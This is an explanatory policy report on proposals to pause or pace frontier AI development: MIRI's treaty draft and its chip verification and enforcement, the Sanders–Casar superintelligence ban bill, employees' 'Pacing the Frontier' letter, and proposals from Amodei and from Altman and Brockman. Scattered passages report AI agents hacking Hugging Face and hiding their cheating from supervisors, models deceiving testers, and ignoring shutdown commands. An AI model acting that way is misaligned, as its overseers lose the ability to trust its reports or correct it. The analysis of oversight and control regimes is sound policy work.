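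The argument for waiting for evidence is that a default ban would definitely have drawbacks, while its benefits are uncertain. Developers have trained dozens of models above MIRI's limit, and none has caused the catastrophe MIRI fears. This suggests that a limit of $10^{24}$ FLOP would stop many harmless runs along with any dangerous ones, though it doesn't show that the next hundredfold increase in compute would be harmless.

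Scholefield and colleagues do not make clear what should happen when test results are inconclusive. They write that the institutes "should be convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, which puts the burden of proof on the developer. But they call for a pause only if the institutes determine that the model does pose such a risk, which puts the burden on the institutes. A model that passed every test but that nobody understood well would fail the first standard and pass the second. Because tests cannot currently certify that a system is safe, many frontier models might be in this position.

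They do suggest a way to make "unacceptable" more precise. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission aims to keep the chance of damage to a reactor's core below 1 in 10,000 a year. An institute could similarly set a maximum risk for AI models and require a "safety case", a structured argument from the developer that its model stays below that limit. Engineers can estimate a reactor's risk from the failure rates of its parts, but nobody has comparable figures for a model that might deceive its testers.

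The institutes' independence is another weak point. Scholefield and colleagues expect that only a country's own institute may be able to run the most sensitive tests on its companies' models, so other countries would have to accept its results. The United States and China would then each judge their own models. China had no official institute in early 2025, although five organisations did similar work between them. Both countries' testers would be under pressure not to stop their own leading company on ambiguous evidence. A fixed limit leaves less room for such pressure, because inspectors can count chips without agreeing on what a model might do.

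### Could a member cheat?

A common objection to any such treaty is that some countries would comply while others carried on in secret. MIRI's main answer is to control the chips. Within 120 days, each country would have to find every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s and place it in a facility open to inspection. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely, but would need approval to move them. Governments would also give the technical body a register of the chips and update it every 90 days.

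New chips would be easier to track than old ones because few companies make them. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of a machine needed to make them. Taiwan is unlikely to sign the treaty because its status is disputed, but it already accepts inspections of its nuclear facilities through an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for chips.

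Inspectors would also have to determine whether a data centre was training a new model or running an old one. They could use cameras, measure power consumption, and rerun a sample of the declared work to check that the results match. Training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so slow cables would make large training runs impractical. If inspectors could not verify what a set of chips was doing, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

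These methods would not find every cluster. Scher and colleagues think clusters of 10,000 chips are probably easy to find, are unsure about clusters of 1,000, and expect difficulty below 100. How much this matters depends on what a hidden cluster could do. The times below use the same assumptions as before and ignore algorithmic improvements.

| Hidden H100 chips | Could others find them? | Time to reach $10^{24}$ FLOP | Time to match Grok 4's training |
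|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Quite difficult | 4 months | 160 years |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days | 16 years |
| 10,000 | Probably | 28 hours | 19 months |
| 100,000 | Yes | 3 hours | 2 months |

A cheater could therefore break the limit with a cluster that others might never find, but could not easily overtake existing models. This conclusion holds only if algorithms do not improve. If they became three times as efficient each year, 1,000 hidden chips could match Grok 4 in about three and a half years, provided the cheater kept up with the improvements. The chip checks are effective only if the research ban holds, and that ban is the hardest part of the agreement to verify.

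Most of the verification methods are also untried on AI. Scholefield and colleagues rank four kinds from most to least feasible: customs and financial records, remote sensing, inspections, and devices built into chips. Scher and colleagues accept an estimate that secure versions of these devices need another two to five years of development. Until then, their agreement would rely on inspectors working permanently at data centres in both countries, including some centres that armed forces or intelligence agencies use.

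China and the United States could also each veto inspections on their own territory. Any party may request an inspection of a suspected site, and the host country must admit inspectors within 24 hours, but the Council has to approve the inspection unanimously. Either government could also block a finding that it had violated the agreement. The earlier draft avoided this flaw by letting a majority order an inspection.

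MIRI tries to make up for this by having each country run its own verification with satellites and spies. The technical body would give both governments all the information it had. Members would also have to offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. These measures might reveal cheating, but the Council would still be unable to act if one of its own members cheated, so the other side would have to act alone.

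Enforcement might have to be quick, because the chips would still exist. If a company could use 1.7 million H100-equivalents for one run, as many as OpenAI could use at the end of 2025, it would pass $10^{24}$ FLOP in about ten minutes and match the compute used to train Grok 4 in three and a half days. In practice, the chips are in many places and a run takes months to prepare, but other countries would still have little time to respond. Destroying the chips would give them years, but Scher and colleagues decided against this to keep existing AI services running. They suggest that the United States and China could instead install switches to shut down each other's clusters.

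### Countries that stay out

The agreement would also have to constrain countries that never signed it. Under MIRI's draft, only members could buy AI chips or the machines to make them, which would give other countries a reason to join. Non-members could still rent computing power in member countries under the same monitoring, but members could cut off that access too. These controls would give members considerable leverage while the supply chain remains so narrow, but less if China's emerging chip industry, or any other country's, began to supply countries outside the agreement.

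If pressure failed, members could use force. Any member could take "protective actions", including sabotaging computers, seizing chips and bombing data centres, if there was credible evidence that a country inside or outside the agreement was trying to build superintelligence. Sanctions and an appeal to the UN Security Council should normally come first, but a member would not need permission from the Security Council or its partners to act. It would have to explain publicly what it was attacking and when it would stop. The Executive Council would review the action afterwards, but if the United States or China had carried out the attack, it could veto an unfavourable verdict.

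Other members would promise not to treat such an attack as aggression, but that promise would not bind a target that had not signed. Scher and colleagues cite Article 51 of the UN Charter, which recognises a right of self-defence, and argue that self-defence may require acting before a superintelligence exists. Many governments would probably not accept that a training run in another country amounts to an armed attack. An airstrike on a nuclear-armed country's data centre might also start the kind of war that the agreement is supposed to prevent.

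Scher and colleagues cite as precedents the Stuxnet computer worm, which destroyed Iranian centrifuges in 2010, and the Israeli and American airstrikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. These show that governments are willing to sabotage or bomb another country's facilities. But Scher and colleagues also acknowledge that India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons without joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and that North Korea left the treaty and built them despite sanctions. A nuclear treaty can still be worth having after four such failures, but if MIRI is right about superintelligence, a single failure of its own treaty could be catastrophic.

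For those who share MIRI's view of the danger, the alternative to a treaty may be worse. MIRI's drafters admit that neither the US nor the Chinese government is worried enough to sign yet, and they would start with smaller steps such as hotlines and shared information. The US–China dialogue announced in 2026 resembles these steps. The drafters estimate that an agreement between the two countries, with no enforcement elsewhere, would hold for perhaps a couple of years before another country caught up. If the United States paused alone, they think the nearest Chinese company would catch up in only about six months.

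## The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act of 2026

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is a bill that would halt advanced AI development in the United States without waiting for a treaty. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, sponsor the bill. They want Congress to prohibit superintelligence permanently and to pause other advanced AI development until a new federal department can regulate it.

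News reports give two dates for the bill because the sponsors publicised it twice. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, announced "forthcoming legislation" on 3 September 2026. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* treats this as the introduction, but the trade publication Forkast noted that the bill did not yet have a number, committee or list of cosponsors. The better date is 23 September, given in the sponsors' second release, which Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. Between the two dates, the sponsors also changed their description of superintelligence in a way that greatly affects what they would ban.

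### What Congress would decide and what it would delegate

Under the bill, Congress itself would decide that nobody may build a superintelligence. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, the ban covers developing, deploying, acquiring and distributing one. Neither release mentions exceptions or conditions for lifting the ban, whereas the 2025 Statement sets two conditions for lifting its own. A later Congress could still repeal the ban with an ordinary law.

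A new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence would make decisions about other advanced AI. Development would stop until the department was "up and running" and had "established clear rules and model review processes". Developers could then apply to resume. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that developers would have to submit plans before development and get final approval before releasing a model to the public. Tom's Guide reports a stricter rule that would require authorisation to develop a qualifying model. Slow decisions by the department would delay training only under the stricter rule.

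The department would also monitor frontier systems "at all stages of the lifecycle", which should include internal use that release rules do not cover. A board of AI experts would advise the department but not make the decisions.

The definition of an advanced model is less clear. Tom's Guide mentions "certain technical requirements", but the sponsors give no figure in either release. An earlier Senate bill, S. 2938 of 2025, does include one. According to the unofficial tracker Congress Docket, it covers any system trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations and lets the Secretary of Energy propose a different definition for Congress to approve. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4's training run used about five times that many operations.

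### A pause that ends when a regulator is ready

The pause ends once a department exists and has written its rules, whether or not anyone has found the technology to be safe.

If the department opened in 2028 and published its rules a year later, the pause would end even if researchers still did not know how to control systems much more capable than today's. The rules could be strict enough to keep every large training run on hold or lax enough to let them all proceed. The pause would continue if Congress refused to fund the department, even if researchers solved the control problem within months.

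Still, an institutional condition has advantages. Anybody can check whether a department has opened and published its rules, whereas the guarantee of safety that PauseAI wants may be impossible to give. The condition would also give a developer that now benefits from delay in regulation a strong reason to want Congress to get the regulator started, though it would have an equally strong reason to lobby for weak rules.

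The sponsors say the rules are there "to ensure safe and secure development and deployment of AI". If the statute contains those words, a campaign group could argue in court that the pause should stay in place because the rules do not ensure safety. But the phrase reads more naturally as a statement of purpose than as a test the rules must pass.

The pause would probably last at least a year or two. The Department of Homeland Security opened about two months after President George W. Bush signed the law creating it in November 2002, but it absorbed 22 existing agencies. A department for AI would have much less to absorb, and federal regulations often take more than a year to write. A President who disliked the department could lengthen the pause by leaving its top post empty, or shorten it by having officials issue minimal rules quickly.

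In an earlier bill, introduced on 25 March, Sanders proposed banning the construction of new data centres until Congress enacts legislation "that safeguards the public from the dangers of artificial intelligence" (U.S. Senate, 2026). That bill would leave the decision to resume with Congress, whereas his September bill would give it to the executive branch.

### Two descriptions of superintelligence

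*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar published with the first announcement, defines a superintelligence as a system that meets either of two tests, one of cognitive ability and one of the power to do harm. Their 23 September release words both tests differently.

| | Summary, 3 September | Release, 23 September |
|---|---|---|
| Level of ability | "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities" | "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities" |
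| Breadth | "across a broad range of domains or tasks" | "across most domains" |
| Systems below that level | Included if they "can easily be modified to exhibit" it | Not mentioned |
| Power to do harm | "sufficient capabilities to plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity" | "sufficient capabilities to destroy or disempower humanity" |
| Example of such harm | "overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government" | "overthrowing the federal government" |

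The clause about modified systems may still be in the bill, since press releases paraphrase. The Associated Press received the bill before other outlets, and its report, published in the Los Angeles Times as *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), gives the second test as the ability to "plan and execute" humanity's destruction or disempowerment. The sponsors' release of the same day omits the words "plan and execute."

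The wording "match or exceed" matters more. AI that equals human reasoning is usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), so the September summary describes a ban on superintelligence that would also cover AGI. Even "exceeds" is a low bar compared with the usual definition, because the sponsors require neither a wide margin nor superiority in nearly all domains. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book popularized the term "superintelligence", requires an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans across virtually all domains", according to Business Today's *What is ‘super intelligence’?*.

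They also do not specify which humans they mean. A system could exceed the average adult at law, chemistry and translation while falling well short of the best lawyers, chemists and translators.

The list of domains also matters. Suppose the department tests a model in 20 domains and finds it better than people in 9, equal in 4 and worse in 7. The model is probably illegal under the summary, because it matches or exceeds people in 13 domains, but legal under the release, because it exceeds them in fewer than half. If the department then splits software, one of the 9, into four domains (writing, testing, repairing and securing code), and the model is better than people at all four, the same model exceeds people in 12 of 23 domains. That is more than half, so it becomes illegal under the release as well.

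According to Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"*, President Trump has since ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" wherever they would have written "Artificial Intelligence". In the same order, dated 29 September, he asked his science adviser to propose a legal definition. For now the new term covers everything the old one did, including ordinary software that makes predictions or recommendations. The bill would have its own definition, so a court could tell the two meanings apart, but voters may find that harder.

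### Would GPT-6 Astra be illegal?

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, the day Sanders and Casar first announced the bill. The company reports in *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of very difficult mathematics problems. It is therefore already better than nearly everyone in at least one domain.

GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve completely, show how much the clause about modification could matter. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reports two scores in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Astra got 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% in one that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. The same model was well below human level or about equal to it depending on the software around it, and adding such software is surely an easy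 modification.

| Reading | Would Astra be prohibited? |
|---|---|
| Exceeds the best humans in most domains | Probably not; nobody has shown this |
| Exceeds the average adult in most domains | Quite likely, if the domains are ones people work in at a computer |
| Matches humans across a broad range of tasks, or easily could | Very likely |
| Can destroy or disempower humanity | No public evidence that it can |

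The bill would also ban systems with what Casar calls "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call, these include the capacity to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify their own functions. The deception criterion could cover almost any modern chatbot, since a user can ask one to write a convincing lie. A narrower rule that covered only systems that deceive people without being told to might still include some current models. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face tried to hide their cheating from the people supervising them.

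Casar also told reporters that the bill targets recursive self-improvement, which Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* defines as AI models building more advanced versions of themselves "without human input". A company could easily avoid this definition, read literally, by letting models do nearly all the work on their successor and having one employee approve each step.

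The bill may not require developers to give up a model that has a precursor trait. The department would "supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities", such as ignoring a command to shut down, which implies that a developer could keep the model after removing them. Tom's Guide also concludes that the bill would not automatically prohibit every existing chatbot.

### Prison, dissolution and destruction

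The maximum penalty for an individual is 20 years in prison. According to Tom's Guide, it would apply to certain company decision-makers, and to people acting outside any company, who violate the law recklessly. American criminal law usually defines recklessness as consciously ignoring a substantial and unjustifiable risk. An executive who approved a training run after staff warned that it might produce a superintelligence would be much easier to convict than one who had no reason to expect it. This standard helps with the problem that nobody can test a model before it exists, because a jury would consider what the executive knew at the time. It could also discourage executives from asking staff whether a run might produce a superintelligence.

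Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". MeriTalk describes this as forced dissolution, which would cancel a company's charter and permanently end its business. Tom's Guide mentions the loss of authorisation to operate and the forfeiture of assets and intellectual property connected with the violation. Forfeiture seems a more practical threat against a company like Google, because dissolving it would disrupt millions of customers who have nothing to do with frontier AI.

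S. 2938 instead relies on a fine of at least \$1 million for each day of a violation, according to the copy on Congress.wiki. The minimum for a full year is \$365 million. A leading system already costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, so a rich company might treat the minimum fine as another development cost, which would be harder to do with a prison sentence.

Sanders and Casar say the prison term is similar to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. But unlike someone building a bomb, a developer might have to guess whether officials will consider a model superhuman. The US Constitution requires a criminal law to give people fair notice of what it forbids. In Johnson v. United States (2015), the Supreme Court struck down part of a sentencing law because it was too unclear about how to estimate the risk posed by a crime and how much risk was needed for it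 to apply. A defendant could make a similar argument about the phrase "most domains".

Resistbot's *Support the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a petition for the bill, summarises the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's reply to the charge of vagueness. He argues that laws often regulate categories that need experts to interpret them, and that by the time anyone can prove a system is superintelligent, it may be too late to act. This is a good argument for letting a department refuse permission, but a weaker one for sending someone to prison over a boundary that experts dispute. The bill could largely avoid the problem by attaching its criminal penalties to training above a published threshold without permission, since a developer can know in advance whether it has permission.

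The department would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. A model is a set of files, so destroying it means deleting every copy, including backups and stolen copies held abroad. This cannot be undone if the department has misjudged the model. Tom's Guide reports that officials could also order a developer to disconnect a system from the internet, modify it or make it inoperative. Taking a system offline first would give experts time to check the department's judgment, provided the system can be safely contained in the meantime.

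### Acting before other countries do

The bill would make it US policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence, to coordinate with allies, and to use measures such as export controls to prevent anyone from developing it elsewhere. The new department would work on the agreements with the State Department. The domestic pause could begin before any of these efforts succeed, so the bill would start with a unilateral pause, which PauseAI's leaders now rule out.

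Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the tech industry, oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. Roll Call quotes him as saying that voluntary commitments based on companies' own tolerance for risk are "not how this works in any other industry". That is a fair argument for binding rules, but it doesn't address what other countries would do in the meantime. The sponsors try to address this with the bill's foreign-policy clauses, but these depend on a President who wants to carry them out, because Congress can declare a policy of seeking a treaty but can't make the President conclude one.

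### Supporters, objections and prospects

Several current employees of AI companies support the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a researcher in OpenAI's Safety Systems team, said that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that "we shouldn't be playing such games", according to the Los Angeles Times. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was not speaking for his employer, called existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the current path. Their support is only weak evidence of how many of their colleagues agree.

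In their first release, the sponsors also cite past promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause development if their safeguards proved inadequate, and they present the bill as a way to hold the companies to those promises. The department would decide whether safeguards were adequate, a judgement each company had reserved for itself.

Some people who share the sponsors' fears still think the bill goes too far. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, said Sanders and Casar "deserve credit" but "a more measured approach is necessary". Others object to any new regulator. Forkast reports that on 1–2 September all the G20 members endorsed principles that favour using existing sector regulators over AI-specific ones. But existing regulators mostly deal with products and uses, so they have little power over training, as the 2023 complaint to the Federal Trade Commission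 about OpenAI showed.

Another objection is that a pause would deprive people of the benefits of better AI. Casar answers that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and says he is excited about the possibility of medical breakthroughs. The bill would allow a specialised tool for reading scans, but it would pause general models and so delay any breakthroughs that depend on them. The ban on precursor traits could also hinder work in biology, because the knowledge of viruses that lets a model help design a vaccine may also let it help design a weapon.

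The bill has little chance of becoming law soon. Republicans control Congress, and lawmakers have struggled to agree on much less sweeping rules. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* mentions a bipartisan group of ten House members who asked their leaders in September to speed up pending AI oversight bills. That looks like an easier route. The Sanders and Casar bill has remained in committee, according to Tom's Guide. If it does not pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027, it will lapse and the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

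Common Dreams reports that Sanders and Casar wanted the bill to be a top priority for Democrats if the party won both houses in the November 2026 midterms. But a Democratic majority alone would not be enough to enact it while Trump is President. He has said that his administration will "only encourage superintelligence", and overriding his veto would take two-thirds of both houses.

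## AI companies and their employees asking for a legal limit on pace

A few people at OpenAI and Google DeepMind support the Sanders and Casar bill. Far more AI company employees have signed a milder request, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They want the US government to support international work on the technology and institutions that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The request had 1,134 signatories when it launched on 28 July 2026 (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*), and the total later passed 1,200.

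The signatories of the new letter include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's Superintelligence Lab, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao, according to Metz and Ghaffary's *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*. The prominent signatories of FLI's 2023 letter included nobody who then ran Anthropic, OpenAI or DeepMind. The new letter came out a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, but the signatories have a broader worry that companies may soon automate AI research, and that models could then improve faster than people can understand or control them.

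AI companies and their employees turn to a government because each company and each country is under pressure not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off if all cooperated, but each does better by not cooperating, whatever the others do. An AI company that slows down can lose customers to a rival that carries on, and if the rival slows down, the company gains by carrying on itself. Both therefore race, even if both would prefer to go slower, unless somebody can hold them to a common limit.

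### The means to slow down and the decision to use them

Mowshowitz stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the employees want to prepare mechanisms for future coordination and are not asking anyone to slow down yet.

The means to slow or pause AI development might include a shared measure of how much AI research the models do themselves, a way to check what a rival's data centre is running, and a law that lets an official give orders. Someone must still decide when to use them. American stock exchanges, for example, can suspend trading, and they have decided in advance to do so for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% before mid-afternoon. The employees are asking for the means to pause AI development, but they do not propose a threshold for using them or say who should set it.

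The employees are in effect asking for someone to build the brakes that Anthony Aguirre of FLI complained in 2023 did not exist. Starting there is practical because people who disagree about whether AI is already too dangerous can still agree to prepare, and the preparation takes time. MIRI's drafters accept an estimate that secure monitoring devices for chips need two to five more years of development.

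But a company can support developing mechanisms to slow AI without agreeing to use them. OpenAI responded to the employees' letter by saying that the world will need to pace AI "at some point in the future", according to The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*. FLI had already objected to that kind of vague timing in 2023. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines and one of the signatories, wanted the companies to start designing the mechanisms themselves before the government got involved.

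People also use the word "pace" to mean different things. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines it as controlling when AI above a specified capability level is developed within a jurisdiction. Under this definition, an authority could make everyone wait until 2030 to develop a certain kind of model. Amodei means that companies should take enough time to make each model safe, and that outside evaluators should confirm it. Under his definition, a company that did its safety work quickly would not have to wait.

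### From blocking releases to blocking training

Before 2026 Anthropic mainly supported transparency laws, such as California's SB 53, because it was unclear what form the dangers would take and how best to test for them. In early June it said the world would benefit from being able to slow AI work or pause it. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) doubted that companies would accept a new institution if it made them share data and perhaps give up competitive advantages.

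A few days later Amodei called for binding rules in his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which Axios covered on 10 June in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The essay compares frontier models to aircraft and proposes regulating them much as the US Federal Aviation Administration regulates planes. A qualified third party would test every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block the release of any model that posed an unacceptable risk. Anthropic's accompanying legislative proposal, also titled *Policy on the AI Exponential*, would let the government "block or deter" deployment.

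A regulator that controls only releases would not deal well with the fourth danger, because it could not stop a company from using an unreleased model to automate its own research. Amodei accepted that tougher measures might become necessary if AI came to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft, but he thought it was too early to write them. He was wary of detailed rules because he had learned from Anthropic's own safety policy that fixed requirements can take up most of the effort while missing the largest risks.

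By September, Amodei had changed his mind about the pace of AI development because models had begun to speed up AI research considerably and the Hugging Face attack had shown how a group of agents could misbehave together (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). He still thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He compares using them for this to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models are much more informative, and he believes even an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the danger.

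Amodei proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators, such as the testing organisation METR, ongoing access similar to an employee's to check whether it followed its own safety practices. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks in a similar way. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Elon Musk also supported Amodei, but according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he expected companies to withhold new capabilities from the public rather than slow their research.

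The September plan gave companies a larger role than the June one. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei's explanation that laws take time and that companies should work together on standards while legislators work on the law.

Amodei returned to legislation on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which outlines a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that builds its own successors, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that a developer would have to assess the risks before training an advanced model or using it internally, and meet mandatory safety thresholds before making its models more capable. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*,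 public agencies or licensed third parties would test the models and could block training as well as deployment.

| | June | September | 30 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| What someone could stop | The release of a dangerous model | Progress beyond limits that companies agree on | Training or release of a dangerous model, and the early use of a new model to build the next |
| Who would decide | The government, after outside tests | Companies together, with government support | Public agencies or licensed third parties, under a statute |
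| How outsiders would check | Tests by a qualified third party | Evaluators working inside the companies | Both |

Between June and November, Amodei moved from proposing intervention at a model's release to proposing it at the start of training, as FLI had in 2023. But FLI wanted to stop all training runs above a certain level, while Amodei would have each run judged individually. He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" because he believes that authoritarian states must not develop it first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that companies can build it safely.

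In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz replies that Amodei's first reason counts against stopping only in America or only at Anthropic, not against a halt that includes China. He wants Amodei to say whether a pause covering everyone would be desirable. He also finds no explanation of why Amodei thinks Anthropic can build such systems safely. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not, which leaves that judgment to Anthropic.

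Amodei's proposed law may also differ less from a pause than he suggests. If an agency could block any training run that failed a safety threshold, and no developer could yet meet the threshold for the next generation of models, all frontier training would stop until one did, which would be a pause with a condition for lifting it. Whether the law could have this effect would depend on how strict the thresholds were and who had the burden of proof.

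Mowshowitz's main worry about the law is enforcement. He expects some companies would write risk assessments that satisfied the rules without revealing much, and he points out that Anthropic wrote a safety framework to comply with California's law in addition to its own policy. He also reports that the companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. The Internet Governance Project predicted this obstacle in June.

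### A wait between generations

Amodei's most specific proposal would require a developer that had trained a much more capable model to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop the next one. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a qualified agency could extend the period. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor, and says it would give people time to study a model before it helps build its successor.

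He wants to prevent full recursive self-improvement, which he thinks is beyond today's models but may be possible soon. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* explains that such self-improvement might raise the risk of people losing control of AI, because how developers secure, monitor and train each model would matter much more if that model could build the next one.

How much a wait slows a company depends on how quickly it can build new models. If a successor takes $B$ days to build and each new model must wait $W$ days before starting on the next, a company can produce

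$$\frac{365}{B+W}$$

generations a year. The table applies this to three building times. It assumes that each model does the work of building its successor and that nothing useful happens during the wait.

| Time to build a successor | No wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 2.0 a year | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 30 days | 12.2 | 8.3 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| 5 days | 73.0 | 19.2 | 5.6 | 3.8 |

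A 90-day wait between models would slow a company that takes half a year per model by about a third. If models could build their successors in five days, the same wait would slow the company by about 95%. The rule therefore has the largest effect in the case Amodei fears, and nobody has to predict when that case will arrive for the rule to work.

A required wait between model generations would not limit how much more capable each generation could be. A company that can release only four generations a year has a reason to make each one a larger step. It could also keep using the older model for research during the wait, so progress would continue at the speed that model allowed. If the wait applied only to models that were much more capable than the last, a company might avoid it by making many small improvements. A regulator would need to measure the total change since the last wait, much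 as the EU has to decide when modifying a model creates a new one.

The default also favours the developer. The company may use the model after the 60- or 90-day wait unless the agency extends it, so an agency with too few staff would allow the model by doing nothing. Notification usually works this way, and it is weaker than the separate power to block a training run. The advantage is that a slow agency could not hold up research indefinitely.

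Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, wants to go further. In The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026), he responded to Amodei's September essay by calling for a ban on self-improving AI and for criminal penalties. Greg Casar answered the November essay by promoting his own bill and saying that laws are better than blog posts, though Amodei was also proposing a law.

### Altman and Brockman's movable limit

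OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, published a proposal a few hours after Amodei's essay, on the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) summarises its two principles. The first would limit how much smarter than people superintelligence may become, with the limit rising as safety methods and human abilities improve. The second would require developers to show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds.

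The first principle goes beyond most safety rules because it would apply even to a system that did exactly what its developers intended. Altman and Brockman argue that people might lose control of a system too far beyond their understanding, however well it behaved. Amodei's law, by contrast, would let a developer train a model of any capability if it met the safety thresholds. The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence is closer to OpenAI's position, since it would prohibit even a safe superintelligence until the public wanted one. But that ban would apply from the start, whereas under OpenAI's proposal there would be no limit until somebody set one.

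To measure capability, OpenAI suggests using perplexity alongside other tests. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text. If the model gave probability $p_i$ to the token that actually came next at position $i$, its perplexity over $N$ tokens is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right).$$

A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1 in 8 has a perplexity of 8, as if it were guessing among eight equally likely options. Lower perplexity is better. OpenAI calls perplexity its closest approximation to a model's IQ and has promised to publish its results over time. According to Diario TI, Amodei welcomed the measure as a step towards a common standard.

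It has serious weaknesses as a legal limit. Diario TI reports that Pachocki, who proposed the measure on 22 November, admitted that it is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. One reason for the first problem is that models split text into tokens differently. Suppose one model divides a passage into 100 tokens and has a perplexity of 8, while another divides it into 150 and has a perplexity of 4. The second looks much better, but both gave the whole passage the same probability, because

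$$8^{100}=4^{150}=2^{300}.$$

Regulators could correct for this by measuring perplexity per character on a fixed set of texts that developers had not seen. The second problem would be harder to correct, because a company could make a model much more capable through post-training while barely changing its perplexity. Perplexity also does not measure how far a model exceeds people, which is what OpenAI wants to limit, because language models have for years been better than people at guessing the next word. Regulators would have to rely mostly on the other tests.

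OpenAI says the first threshold should depend mainly on whether people can still monitor what models do. This criterion is more useful than a perplexity score because it concerns a specific safeguard. But according to Diario TI, a Spanish-language site, Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it. The site adds that their proposal gives governments no specific role, which it considers the main difference from Amodei's.

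Altman had been clearer in August. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reported that he wanted the government to control both the tools for pacing AI and the decisions about using them, so that they would be subject to democratic processes. In 2023 he, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, had also argued that people should set the limits democratically, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence*. On 30 November Altman still wrote that "society will have to decide" how much smarter than people AI should become. Infobae's *OpenAI sobre la superinteligencia* (2026) reports the same view from the essay, that the decision does not belong to the companies alone. This view is compatible with a law, but also with companies agreeing on a limit among themselves and citing public opinion in support.

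### Delays that a company can undo

Both companies have slowed some of their own work. OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models in September to work on safety and security, and says the suspension had a "real competitive cost". It complains that it often has to make such decisions without knowing whether other companies apply similar standards.

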